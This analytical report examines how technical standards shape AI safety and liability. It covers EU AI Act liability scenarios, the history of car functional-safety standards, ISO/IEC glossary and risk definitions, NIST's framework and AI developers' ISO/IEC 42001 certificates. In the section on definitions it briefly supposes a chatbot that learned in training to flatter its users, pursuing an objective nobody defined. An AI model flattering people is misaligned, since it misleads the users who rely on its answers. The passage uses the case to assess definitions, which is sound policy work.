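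In the first scenario, a demanding harmonised standard exists. It requires developers to test in rain and darkness and keep the results, and it caps the share of cyclists a system may miss. The cyclist asks for the rain results, and the developer has none. The cyclist's expert runs the standard's test and finds that the software misses ten times as many cyclists as the standard permits.

The developer can point out that the standard is voluntary, but it then has to show that it reached an appropriate level of robustness some other way, which is difficult without any tests in rain. If the court finds a breach of the AI Act, it must presume that the software was defective. It must also presume that the defect caused the collision, because hitting a cyclist is the typical result of failing to detect one. The development-risk defence fails too, since the standard called for testing in rain. The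 cyclist will probably win, and the developer's lawyers may well advise it to settle.

A weak standard might require the developer to "consider relevant environmental conditions" and document its conclusions. The developer could comply in full by writing a page stating that it considered rain and judged the risk acceptable. If the Commission had cited the standard, the developer would also have the presumption of conformity.

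The cyclist's case is now harder. She has to argue that the software breached the AI Act even though it conforms to a standard that the Commission accepted. The developer's expert can testify that no recognised document called for a test in rain. Her own expert has to design such a test, defend its pass mark and show that a safer system was ready for use in 2029. She may still win, especially if the court follows the reasoning of the airbag case or presumes a defect because of the technical complexity. The developer can't easily claim that the law forced it to sell a defective product, because nothing prevented it from testing more. But the cyclist will need more money and patience, and she might accept a small settlement.

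The developer did the same careless thing in both versions, but with the weak standard it had a respectable explanation. If the committee had published nothing, the developer would have lacked that explanation, and the experts would have argued directly about research papers and competitors' practice.

The effect on developers who never go to court may be larger. Suppose testing in rain and fixing the faults found would cost €1 million, and that without this work the developer expects to cause five injuries at €400,000 each. If claimants win 80% of such cases under the demanding standard, the developer can expect to pay €1.6 million, and if they win 60% with no standard, €1.2 million. Testing is cheaper in both cases. If claimants win only 30% under the weak standard, the developer can expect to pay €600,000, and it will skip the tests if it cares only about money.

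These percentages are invented, and there is little evidence on how much a weak AI standard would reduce claimants' chances. The Commission cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act only in October 2026, so courts have had almost no opportunity to use one. A weak standard could also do some good by making a developer think about rain for the first time, but it isn't safe to assume that any standard is better than none.

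A demanding standard can protect developers too. If the company had passed the rain tests and the cyclist had been one of the rare cases that the standard tolerates, she would probably find it harder to win her case. That protection is easier to justify, because the developer had to make the junction safer for everyone else to get it.

A delegate who cannot get a numerical limit into a standard can still try to keep developers from using the standard as a legal defence. The Commission's checklist bars a harmonised standard from interpreting the law, so the drafters cannot write that compliance is no defence. They can state which conditions the tests do not cover, such as heavy rain, and require the developer to record whether it tested for them separately. The developer could then hardly claim that following the standard had dealt with the danger from those conditions. This requirement would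 put little burden on companies, so negotiators may accept it even if they would reject a numerical limit.

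## What experts achieved in car and functional safety standards

Supporters of standards work often point to cars, where engineers on committees wrote documents that manufacturers and suppliers now use worldwide. Most of these documents deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly or failing harmlessly. Erdmann (2008), in *How functional safety helps to save lives*, gives the example of the Buncefield fuel depot in England. In December 2005, workers were pumping fuel into a sound tank when the switch that should have detected overfilling failed. The fuel spilled, vaporised and exploded, and the fire burned for four days. A functional safety engineer would have asked how often such a switch fails, how anyone would notice, and what else would stop the pumps.

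### From industrial plants to driverless cars

The car standards are based on IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in any industry. Bell and Smith presented a draft at a conference in February 1991 (*Overview of Draft IEC International Standard*). IEC published the first part in December 1998, nearly eight years later.

Germany adopted IEC 61508 as a national standard in 2001, which drew attention in the German car industry. *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* (Ross, 2016) recounts what followed. A group of experts from German manufacturers and suppliers outlined a version for cars in 2004. An international group first met in Berlin in autumn 2005, with the largest delegations from France and Germany. ISO published the result as ISO 26262 in November 2011, after about seven years of work. A second edition followed in 2018.

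ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. But a car can cause a crash while every part works as designed, for example if its camera software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. ISO issued it in 2019 as a publicly available specification, which is an interim document that needs less agreement than a full standard. It became a full standard in 2022.

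Both documents assumed that a human supervised the car, according to *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). In April 2020, the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, after less than two years of work.

ISO/PAS 8800, another interim specification, followed in December 2024 and covers AI in production road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

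### How ISO 26262 sets an integrity level

ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to assess how dangerous a malfunction would be, and that assessment determines how much care the design needs. The standard does not specify how to build a steering system or a brake.

A team of analysts first lists the ways in which a system could malfunction and the driving situations in which this could happen. It then rates each combination on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* summarises:

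- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It measures how often the driving situation arises, not how often the part fails. E4 usually means more than 10% of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). C3 usually means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm.

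The team looks up the three ratings in a grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces. The result is either QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough, or an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. This is the part of the grid for S3:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
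| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Each step down in severity lowers the level by one. If any of the three ratings is zero, ISO 26262 requires nothing further for that event.

In electric power steering, for example, a motor adds to the driver's effort. If a faulty sensor reports that the driver is turning the wheel when they are not, the motor could pull the car sideways at motorway speed. The car could hit a barrier or another vehicle, so severity is S3. People often drive fast enough for this to be dangerous, so exposure is E4. Few drivers could correct the car in time, so controllability is C3. On the grid, these three ratings correspond to ASIL D. The steering manufacturer JTEKT also puts power steering in the highest class on all three scales.

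The team then writes a safety goal, such as "the steering must not turn the wheels without a valid command", which carries the ASIL D rating. The rating passes down to the sensors, chips and software that the goal depends on. For hardware, the target is less than one random failure that violates the goal per 100 million hours of operation. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, that would allow up to four such failures a year. No more than 1% of the hardware's faults, weighted by how often they occur, should lead directly to the hazard.

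Software has no comparable failure rate, so ISO 26262 calls for more rigorous methods as the level rises. At ASIL D, it strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome by itself, and it requires someone independent of the department that built the system to assess its safety. ASIL A has no numerical target for random hardware failures.

To meet the goal, the designer might add a second sensor and a circuit that switches off the motor if their readings differ. The driver can then still steer, with more effort. A steer-by-wire car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels can't be steered this way, so the designer needs a backup that keeps the steering working after a fault. Becker, Brewer and colleagues applied the method to both kinds of system in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*,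 written for the US Department of Transportation.

The grid is precise, but its input ratings often depend on judgement. If the power assistance merely cuts out, most drivers can still steer, and a team might rate controllability as C1, C2 or C3. With S3 and E4, these choices lead to ASIL B, C or D, with very different costs. *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System* (2020) argues that heavier steering forces and new driver-assistance features have changed the appropriate level, and that the definition of controllability is "not fully mature". Controllability also depends on whether the driver is paying attention, so Becker and colleagues treated engaged and disengaged drivers of partly automated cars separately.

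*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), written for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, compared ISO 26262 with five other standards. Van Eikema Hommes found that manufacturers could improve their exposure and controllability ratings with data from purpose-built experiments, and that severity alone could serve as the measure of risk for software. She also found that process standards would benefit from a precise definition of "unreasonable risk", which ISO 26262 is supposed to prevent.

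A mechanism like this gives its drafters a lot of influence. If they changed a single cell of the grid from B to C, suppliers around the world would have to do more work on every hazard in that cell, even if the drafters knew nothing about the parts involved. But their influence depends on the manufacturers' own analysts, who choose the ratings and have some reason to choose low ones.

### What individual experts did

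Philip Koopman's work on UL 4600 is the clearest example of one expert's influence. Koopman was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, a small safety company run by Mike Wagner. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later, Wagner spoke at an Underwriters Laboratories event, and Deborah Prince, a standards manager there, then began talking to him about a standard. A draft appeared in March 2019, and a panel of 31 experts approved the text after receiving hundreds of comments.

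Koopman calls himself the standard's "primary author" in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), and more modestly "a principal contributor" in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes him as the lead technical contributor, and the publisher says it partnered with him to drive the standard's development. These accounts agree that his role was central, although the magazine interviewed him and the publisher had an interest in promoting its expert. None of them shows what the panel would have produced without him.

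UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Much of the 281-page standard lists things a developer should consider, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre marks on fresh asphalt. It also includes some specific requirements. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a developer showing that a vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably must at least report how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that do not exist.

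But UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes. Whoever writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). An independent assessor must check the case, but the developer can use its own employee and need not publish anything. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside assessor.

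Koopman had been highly successful at changing the text of UL 4600, but he could not make developers follow it, and he did not think voluntary adoption was enough. Three years after the standard was published, he asked Congress to require self-driving vehicles to conform to it, along with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and two other standards. He argued that competition and pressure from investors gave companies "a huge incentive to cut corners on safety."

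The records of other experts mostly show which posts they held. Ron Bell of Britain's Health and Safety Executive chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety. He describes his history of the field, *Safety critical systems* (2017), as "essentially a personal account". Simon Burton, a professor at York, convenes the ISO group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800, according to Ladkin (2025) in *Waymo cars coming to London*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Highways News reported in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* that Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick co-led a new ISO standard on simulation for automated vehicles. A convenor can affect a text, but holding these posts does not show which requirements, if any, exist because of the person who held them.

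These experts were also largely insiders. Bell worked for a regulator, Ross worked for a major car supplier, and Koopman had more than 20 years of research on the subject and a standards body that wanted his draft. Their careers are little evidence of what a newcomer could achieve as one of many delegates.

### Evidence of safer cars

There is reasonable evidence that engineers use these standards. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, calls ISO 26262 the recognised standard for functional safety in cars. The work on steering described above uses its technical vocabulary throughout, including the integrity levels. UL 4600 is less widely used. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, reports that the driverless-vehicle companies Waymo and Aurora refer to it in their safety documents, and that the trucking company Gatik calls it the ideal foundation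 for its safety case.

It is harder to tell how much the standards changed what engineers did. Uber's self-driving unit published its own safety case framework in July 2019, nine months before UL 4600 came out. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, sat on the UL 4600 panel and said Uber had a lot to contribute because it had already been working on the problem. He also said the standard forces a company to structure its safety argument, so it may have improved the work even of companies that had already started. Aurora observes that important safety features often reach vehicles well before any standard or federal rule covers them.

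Carmakers had other reasons to be careful. While members were still voting on the final draft of ISO 26262, the US National Academies described its influence as uncertain and noted that manufacturers already had much to lose from lawsuits, warranty claims and damage to their brands.

The evidence on accidents is very thin. A good study would compare crashes caused by electronic faults in cars developed with and without ISO 26262, but the data are poor. When NHTSA studied automated lane-centring systems, it found that two major US crash databases had no code for crashes that such systems might have caused. It also reviewed recalls for model years 2002 to 2015 and found none directly attributable to these systems. That could mean the systems were safe, few cars had them, or nobody traced the failures.

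Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, according to an insurance institute's study described in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026). But the study does not show that a standard caused the lower crash rate. Waymo had its own safety methods, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 only as a "suggested standard" that prescribes no overall design process.

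Some governments are now writing binding rules. China released a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The US government is also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Voluntary standards may have influenced such rules. China was already adopting one of them, UL 4600, as a national standard in 2023, according to Prince in ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023), but this does not show that the mandatory standard draws on UL 4600.

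### Functional safety and AI

In January 2024, SC 42 published ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which covers three uses of AI. An AI system can perform a safety function, such as stopping a machine when a camera detects a hand. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls. Engineers can also use AI to design safety functions.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. SC 42 is writing it in a joint working group with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. According to BSI, the project is needed because existing standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. The committee-draft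 vote on the part containing examples, one of three, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Ladkin, a safety researcher in Germany, described "a furious amount of work" on the series in 2025, with some insightful drafts and substantial questions still open.

Guarding an AI system with a conventional safety function is attractive because nobody has to prove that the AI is reliable. If an AI-guided robot arm swings towards a worker, a light barrier can cut its power whatever command the AI sends. This works because the arm can cause harm in only a few ways, and cutting the power stops them all. A general-purpose model that writes code and sends messages can cause harm in many more ways, and recognising them may require another AI system. Developers can still limit such a model's access to tools and networks by conventional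 means, so the approach partly applies to these models too.

### How well the comparison fits frontier AI

Car standards had several advantages. Engineers could measure failures, designs were fairly stable, many countries approved vehicles before sale, and manufacturers feared lawsuits. Few of these advantages apply fully to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

Car crashes are common enough to count, although the worst ones are rare. Koopman puts the American average at about one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had exactly this death rate, it would have an e^(−*n*) chance of covering *n* hundred million miles without a death, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3. A company would therefore need roughly 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse than average. Nobody can wait for enough AI catastrophes to estimate their rate.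 Developers can measure smaller failures, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but it is uncertain how well these predict a catastrophe.

The integrity-level method would therefore be difficult to apply. Its severity scale stops at fatal injuries and does not distinguish one death from a million. Estimates of exposure would be mostly guesswork, and a developer that considered the scenario implausible could choose E0 and avoid all further requirements. Controllability would depend on whether people could notice and stop a misbehaving model, which is one of the main points experts disagree on.

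Frontier AI also lacks stable designs. A power steering system does one job, and its manufacturer can reuse much of the design for years. Driverless cars already differ, because a software update or a new city may make old evidence less relevant. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a cautious statistical method for deciding how much of that evidence still counts. Frontier developers replace their models within months, and people use them for tasks that nobody listed in advance. This makes it hard to write a safety case for "a given application in a given environment".

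In Europe, an authority must approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN members have agreed that autonomous cars should have to be at least as safe as a human driver to be approved, according to Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so approval was never essential to the spread of ISO 26262. But neither the EU nor the US generally requires an authority to approve a frontier model before release, so there is no natural point at which a developer has to show that it followed a standard.

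Liability pressure carries over better to AI, since people can sue developers and use published standards as evidence. It works best for harms that a company could afford to pay for. A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, and the threat of damages cannot make a company account for losses beyond its assets.

UL 4600 is probably a closer precedent for frontier AI than ISO 26262, because its drafters also had to write a standard before the industry had settled on a technology or a way to test it. A similar document could require a developer to explain why it believes a model will not cause a catastrophe, and to support each step with evidence. If the drafters copied UL 4600 too closely, the developer would decide what counts as safe and could appoint its own employee to check the argument. A safety-minded expert could do a lot of good by persuading the drafters to require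 an outside assessor and a statement, written before testing begins, of which results would stop the release.

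## Definitions and framework standards that later rules build on

People who write standards, laws and audit checklists copy definitions from earlier standards, so an expert who improves the right definition could influence later rules. A requirement affects only the companies that follow the standard it appears in. Definitions may also last longer, because once dozens of documents rely on a term, committees tend to leave it alone rather than risk affecting all of them.

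### How a glossary spreads

The glossary for international AI standards is ISO/IEC 22989, which SC 42 published in July 2022. It defines terms and describes the stages of an AI system's life, from inception to retirement. CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard in June 2023. The national bodies of 34 countries then had until December to adopt it as a national standard, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition. Australia adopted an identical text in August 2023, according to Standards Australia's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023).

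Other documents soon relied on the ISO/IEC 22989 glossary. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) relates testing techniques to the glossary's life-cycle stages. The standard described in StandICT.eu's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* bases its AI-specific processes on the glossary and on ISO/IEC 23053, SC 42's framework for machine learning. FAME's *Artificial intelligence system (AI system)* (2025) shows that a taxonomy for automated driving, developed outside SC 42, copied the glossary's definition of an AI system.

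More standards are likely to use these definitions and frameworks. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 61 projects in progress. Writing as chair of the European committee JTC 21, Hallensleben (2025) says in *Generative AI and international standardization* that the committee aims to reuse as much of SC 42's output as possible, to save time and limit divergence.

### The definition of an AI system

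In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They found that most official definitions go back to a few sources, mainly a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and the 2019 work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's expert group adopted the textbook's picture of an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. SC 42 worded its own definition differently, but an annex to ISO/IEC 22989 matches the standard's AI life cycle to the OECD's.

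| Text | Kind of system | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019) | "machine-based system" | "a given set of Objectives" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | "engineered system" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" |
| AI Act (2024) | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |

The Commission adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its 2021 proposal. The final Act moved towards a revised definition that OECD members approved in November 2023 and that OECD (2024) explains. The OECD, in turn, shaped its revision partly to fit the definitions that the EU and others were then negotiating.

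The difference over objectives is small but relevant to safety. A chatbot that has learned during training to flatter its users has an objective that nobody defined. ISO/IEC 22989 still covers the chatbot because its developer gave it some purpose, but the wording doesn't indicate that a system might pursue anything else. The phrase "implicit objectives" at least allows for that possibility.

This history supports the claim that a definition can end up in law, but it supports joining SC 42 less strongly. An expert who spent 2020 working on SC 42's definition would have improved a widely used glossary, but the EU's legislators took most of their wording from the OECD, so the OECD's expert group was the better place to influence the EU's definition.

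Copying also spreads mistakes. In 2019 the OECD distinguished a "model", which represents the system's surroundings, from the "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs. In 2022 it simplified its diagram and relabelled the operational logic "AI model", although its text still described the model as a representation. By 2024 it was using the term in several conflicting senses. The confusion did little harm in a non-binding document, but it matters more in the AI Act, which gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems and has no general definition of a model.

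If a company licenses another developer's language model and removes the filter that blocks dangerous answers, it is unclear whether the company has changed the model or only the system around it. Sun and colleagues would define the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, such as the interface. Under these definitions, the company has changed only the system.

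A Chinese court had to make a similar distinction when it convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the app had elicited the material.

### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation using the guide, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on managing AI risks, applies this approach to AI. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and providers must consider harms to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

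Suppose a company's hiring software unfairly rejects 500 applicants a year. Few of them find out, so the company expects to pay only €40,000 a year in settlements, while fixing the software would cost €150,000 a year. A manager who measures risk against the company's financial objectives could call this a minor risk and accept it. Under the Act's definition, the manager has to consider the harm to all 500 applicants, even if few of them sue.

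The gap grows with the size of the harm. A company that measures risk only against its own survival and profits will list nothing worse than bankruptcy in its risk register, even for an accident that could kill thousands of people.

The two definitions of risk can lead to the same decision. If a company makes the fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, a threat to it counts as a risk under ISO 31000. SC 42 has also published ISO/IEC 42005, guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. But a company chooses its own objectives, while the Act fixes the harms a provider must consider.

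*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws the same contrast. It finds that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that managing risks to individuals is fundamentally different.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act. According to Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, officials at the EU's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that parts of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's final text. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" between the standard's management system and the Act's, in both the concept of risk and the overall objective. It ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, on quality management, so companies that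 adopt it to satisfy customers cannot rely on it to meet that article.

A better definition of risk would probably not have been enough to get ISO/IEC 42001 accepted. The JRC researchers wanted standards that follow a product through its whole life, whereas existing international standards focus on the organisation. Smith adds that a harmonised standard must not let providers choose arbitrarily from a list of controls, as he says ISO/IEC 42001 does. ISO/IEC 23894 was never a candidate, because a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

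SC 42's delegates also had little freedom to redefine risk, because ISO gives all its management system standards, from quality to information security, the same structure and core terms so that a company can run several of them together. Definitions are worth influencing because they last, but that also makes a bad one hard to fix.

In October 2024, JTC 21 approved a project for a European replacement, which produced EN 18286. In that standard, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act, which Smith says surprises many people new to this kind of regulation. A company that measures quality by customer satisfaction may therefore have to change what it checks.

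ISO/IEC 42001 still influenced the European text. The draft of EN 18286 had notes for companies that already used the international standard and an annex matching the two documents. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, concluded that most organisations could "adapt rather than rebuild" their systems. SC 42's work on organisational procedures remained useful in Europe even though the Commission rejected its concept of risk.

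The original concept of risk remains in use outside Europe. In July 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Their auditors check how a company handles risk as ISO/IEC 42001 defines it, so the definition can affect what they ask to see.

### NIST's framework as a template

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The first part discusses AI risks and the characteristics of trustworthy systems. The second sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

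- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and make sure that staff can raise concerns.
- Map: establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and prepare for incidents.

For hiring software, a company might make a named manager responsible for fairness, list the groups the software could disadvantage, compare their rejection rates and withdraw the software if the gap is too wide. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, which describe what an organisation should have in place. It sets no maximum gap, because it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

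Sun and colleagues note that NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, including harm to people and the environment as well as to organisations. This definition is closer to the AI Act's than to ISO 31000's, although NIST also borrowed from ISO 31000.

Later authors have found the four functions easy to reuse. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI keeps them and lists suggested actions under each, and Texas named that profile in its AI law. Colorado's original AI act referred to the main framework. Outside experts have also written profiles for the most capable models. Such a profile does not need the agreement of dozens of national bodies, so the template can spread faster than a committee standard.

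However, a template has fairly little influence on the content of later rules. A later author who keeps the four functions still has to decide what belongs under them, and a company can "measure" a risk with a trivial test or a demanding one. The framework helps mostly by making it harder to leave out a whole stage, such as asking who could be harmed.

### Revisions for generative AI and agents

SC 42 is now updating its glossary for generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. According to DIN's *Information technology*, work on the update, Amendment 1, began in May 2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), between August and November 2025. Its catalogue entry gives March 2027 as the publication date, so the roughly 12-page document will have taken nearly three years.

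The draft amendment adds terms such as "large language model", "foundation model" and "prompt". It also defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", which is of little help because the glossary already defines a model as a representation of something, such as a process or data. Sun and colleagues argue that today's leading language models, which carry out tasks and make decisions, do not obviously represent anything, and the amendment does not clear up that confusion.

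The draft's short passage on alignment shows what a safety expert could contribute. It describes alignment as ensuring that an AI system's "use and outcomes are aligned with the values and expectations of humans", which is partly circular. It also concerns how people use a system and what results, whereas alignment researchers usually focus on the system's own goals. A developer could claim to meet the description by filtering out harmful answers, even if the underlying model still generated them.

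The passage appears in a clause on societal impact and creates no requirement, so it does little harm for now. But a later standard on alignment might well build on it, and a safety researcher could have proposed better wording during the ballot with fairly little work.

ISO/IEC's parallel revision of the machine-learning framework (ISO/IEC, 2025) has also reached the draft stage. In October 2024 SC 42 opened a ballot on *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, and it has since added the project to its programme. The proposed scope includes "the stakeholders facing the risks", which delegates could use to argue for focusing the text on harm to people. Because the document is guidance, it could not by itself give a presumption of conformity in Europe.

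Standards for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, are further behind. Since 2022, ISO/IEC 22989 has defined an "AI agent" as anything automated that reacts to its surroundings and acts to achieve its goals, which is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. The definition does not mention the abilities that make current agents risky, such as working for hours with access to a company's files and accounts.

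According to the ISO/IEC JTC 1 plan, SC 42's data group intended to look at data management for agents within 12 months. Over 36 months, its applications group would identify possible projects on agents, and its glossary group would consider revising its existing texts. Another group listed a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) for five or more years ahead. In October 2025, SC 42 also registered a second amendment to the glossary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, whose title does not indicate what it changes.

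### Overruled or irrelevant definitions

Lawmakers can override a committee's definition. The EU did so with both "AI system" and "risk", and the Commission then rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of the difference. JTC 21 is also preparing its own guide to the key terms behind the AI Act standards, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, but it will contain no requirements.

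This is a serious objection, but overriding a definition takes work, and it changes the meaning only where the new law applies. The Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 22989 from July 2026 still refers to "human-defined objectives", about two years after the EU adopted different words. A government without the EU's staff or its own standards committee will probably be more inclined to adopt the international text unchanged. Even the EU's legislators borrowed from the OECD. The best time to influence a legal definition is therefore before legislators begin drafting, when they are looking for a text to copy.

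The objection that most terminology changes nobody's conduct is harder to answer. Amendment 1 defines "token" and "attention", and no developer would train or release a model differently if SC 42 reworded those definitions. A definition affects conduct when a duty depends on it, because it then determines which systems a rule covers, who must comply or which harms they must count. The definitions of "AI system", "AI model" and "risk" can affect conduct in this way, unlike most of the glossary.

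Even for "risk", the Commission's decision shows only that a definition can help disqualify a standard and cause a committee to write another. It does not show that any developer built a safer system as a result. A delegate with limited time should probably concentrate on the few terms that a planned law or certification scheme will use. "Agent" could become one of those terms if governments start to regulate agents separately, and SC 42's current definition would then be a poor starting point.

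## How standards reach developers without legal force

Even when no law mentions a standard, a developer may follow it because a customer asks for it, an insurer rewards it or its own engineers find it useful. These pressures can take effect sooner than legislation and in more countries. But the people who apply them mostly want to protect themselves, and often accept less than a safety-minded delegate would want.

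### Customers and public buyers

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI assistant. Its purchasing staff worry that the assistant will leak customers' data or give advice that gets the bank sued. Purchasing staff can rarely test a language model themselves, so they ask the supplier for a certificate or write a standard into the contract. A supplier that wants the sale then pays for an audit.

The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that governance standards make commercial contracts easier, and that public buyers should refer to existing standards instead of inventing their own requirements. It concedes that many organisations struggle to adopt AI standards because they lack awareness, technical expertise or clarity about the law.

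Buyers can get a safer product without changing the model inside it. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists FedRAMP-compliant versions of ChatGPT and the company's developer platform for US government customers. FedRAMP is the federal security programme for cloud services. These customers get extra security controls around the model, but nothing in the list suggests that the government's demands changed how OpenAI trains models or decides to release them.

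Most buyers also have little bargaining power. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to the AI insurance report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A bank that refuses to buy from one of them has few alternatives. It also has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, since the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

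A delegate who uses this route should expect some suspicion. The ICC paper lists "policy-driven standard setting", in which participants use standards projects to advance their own policy agendas, among the causes of overlapping standards. Other participants will probably be more receptive to a clause that helps buyers compare products than to one presented as a defence against catastrophe.

### The developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

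The certificate AI developers most often show customers is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold one, according to the think tank CEPA. Meta is not on its list. Private certification bodies carry out the audits, not ISO itself.

The companies describe the scope of their certificates differently:

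- OpenAI's covers its consumer and business products and its models, in the company's role as "an AI producer and AI provider", according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*.
- Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*.
- Microsoft names Azure AI Foundry Models, through which it offers models to business customers, and Security Copilot.
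- IBM's covers the management system for its Granite open-source language models, as Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, explain.
- Anthropic's covers "our AI management system", according to the announcement by Anthropic (2025). A support article by Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work.

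An auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, documented decisions, monitored performance and responded to problems. CEPA points out that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". But a Google product update (2024) claimed the certificate showed that Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly".

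EY CertifyPoint, which audited Google's quality management system under a different standard, warns on the certificate that it examined only samples and gives no assurance about the organisation's performance. The same limits apply to any audit of a management system.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could partly help someone make a pathogen, and decides to release it anyway. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask who assessed the risk, which criteria they used and who approved the decision. If the records were in order, the auditor would have little basis to object, because the standard does not set the level of risk at which a company must stop. The audit could still help if the auditor found that nobody had assessed the risk.

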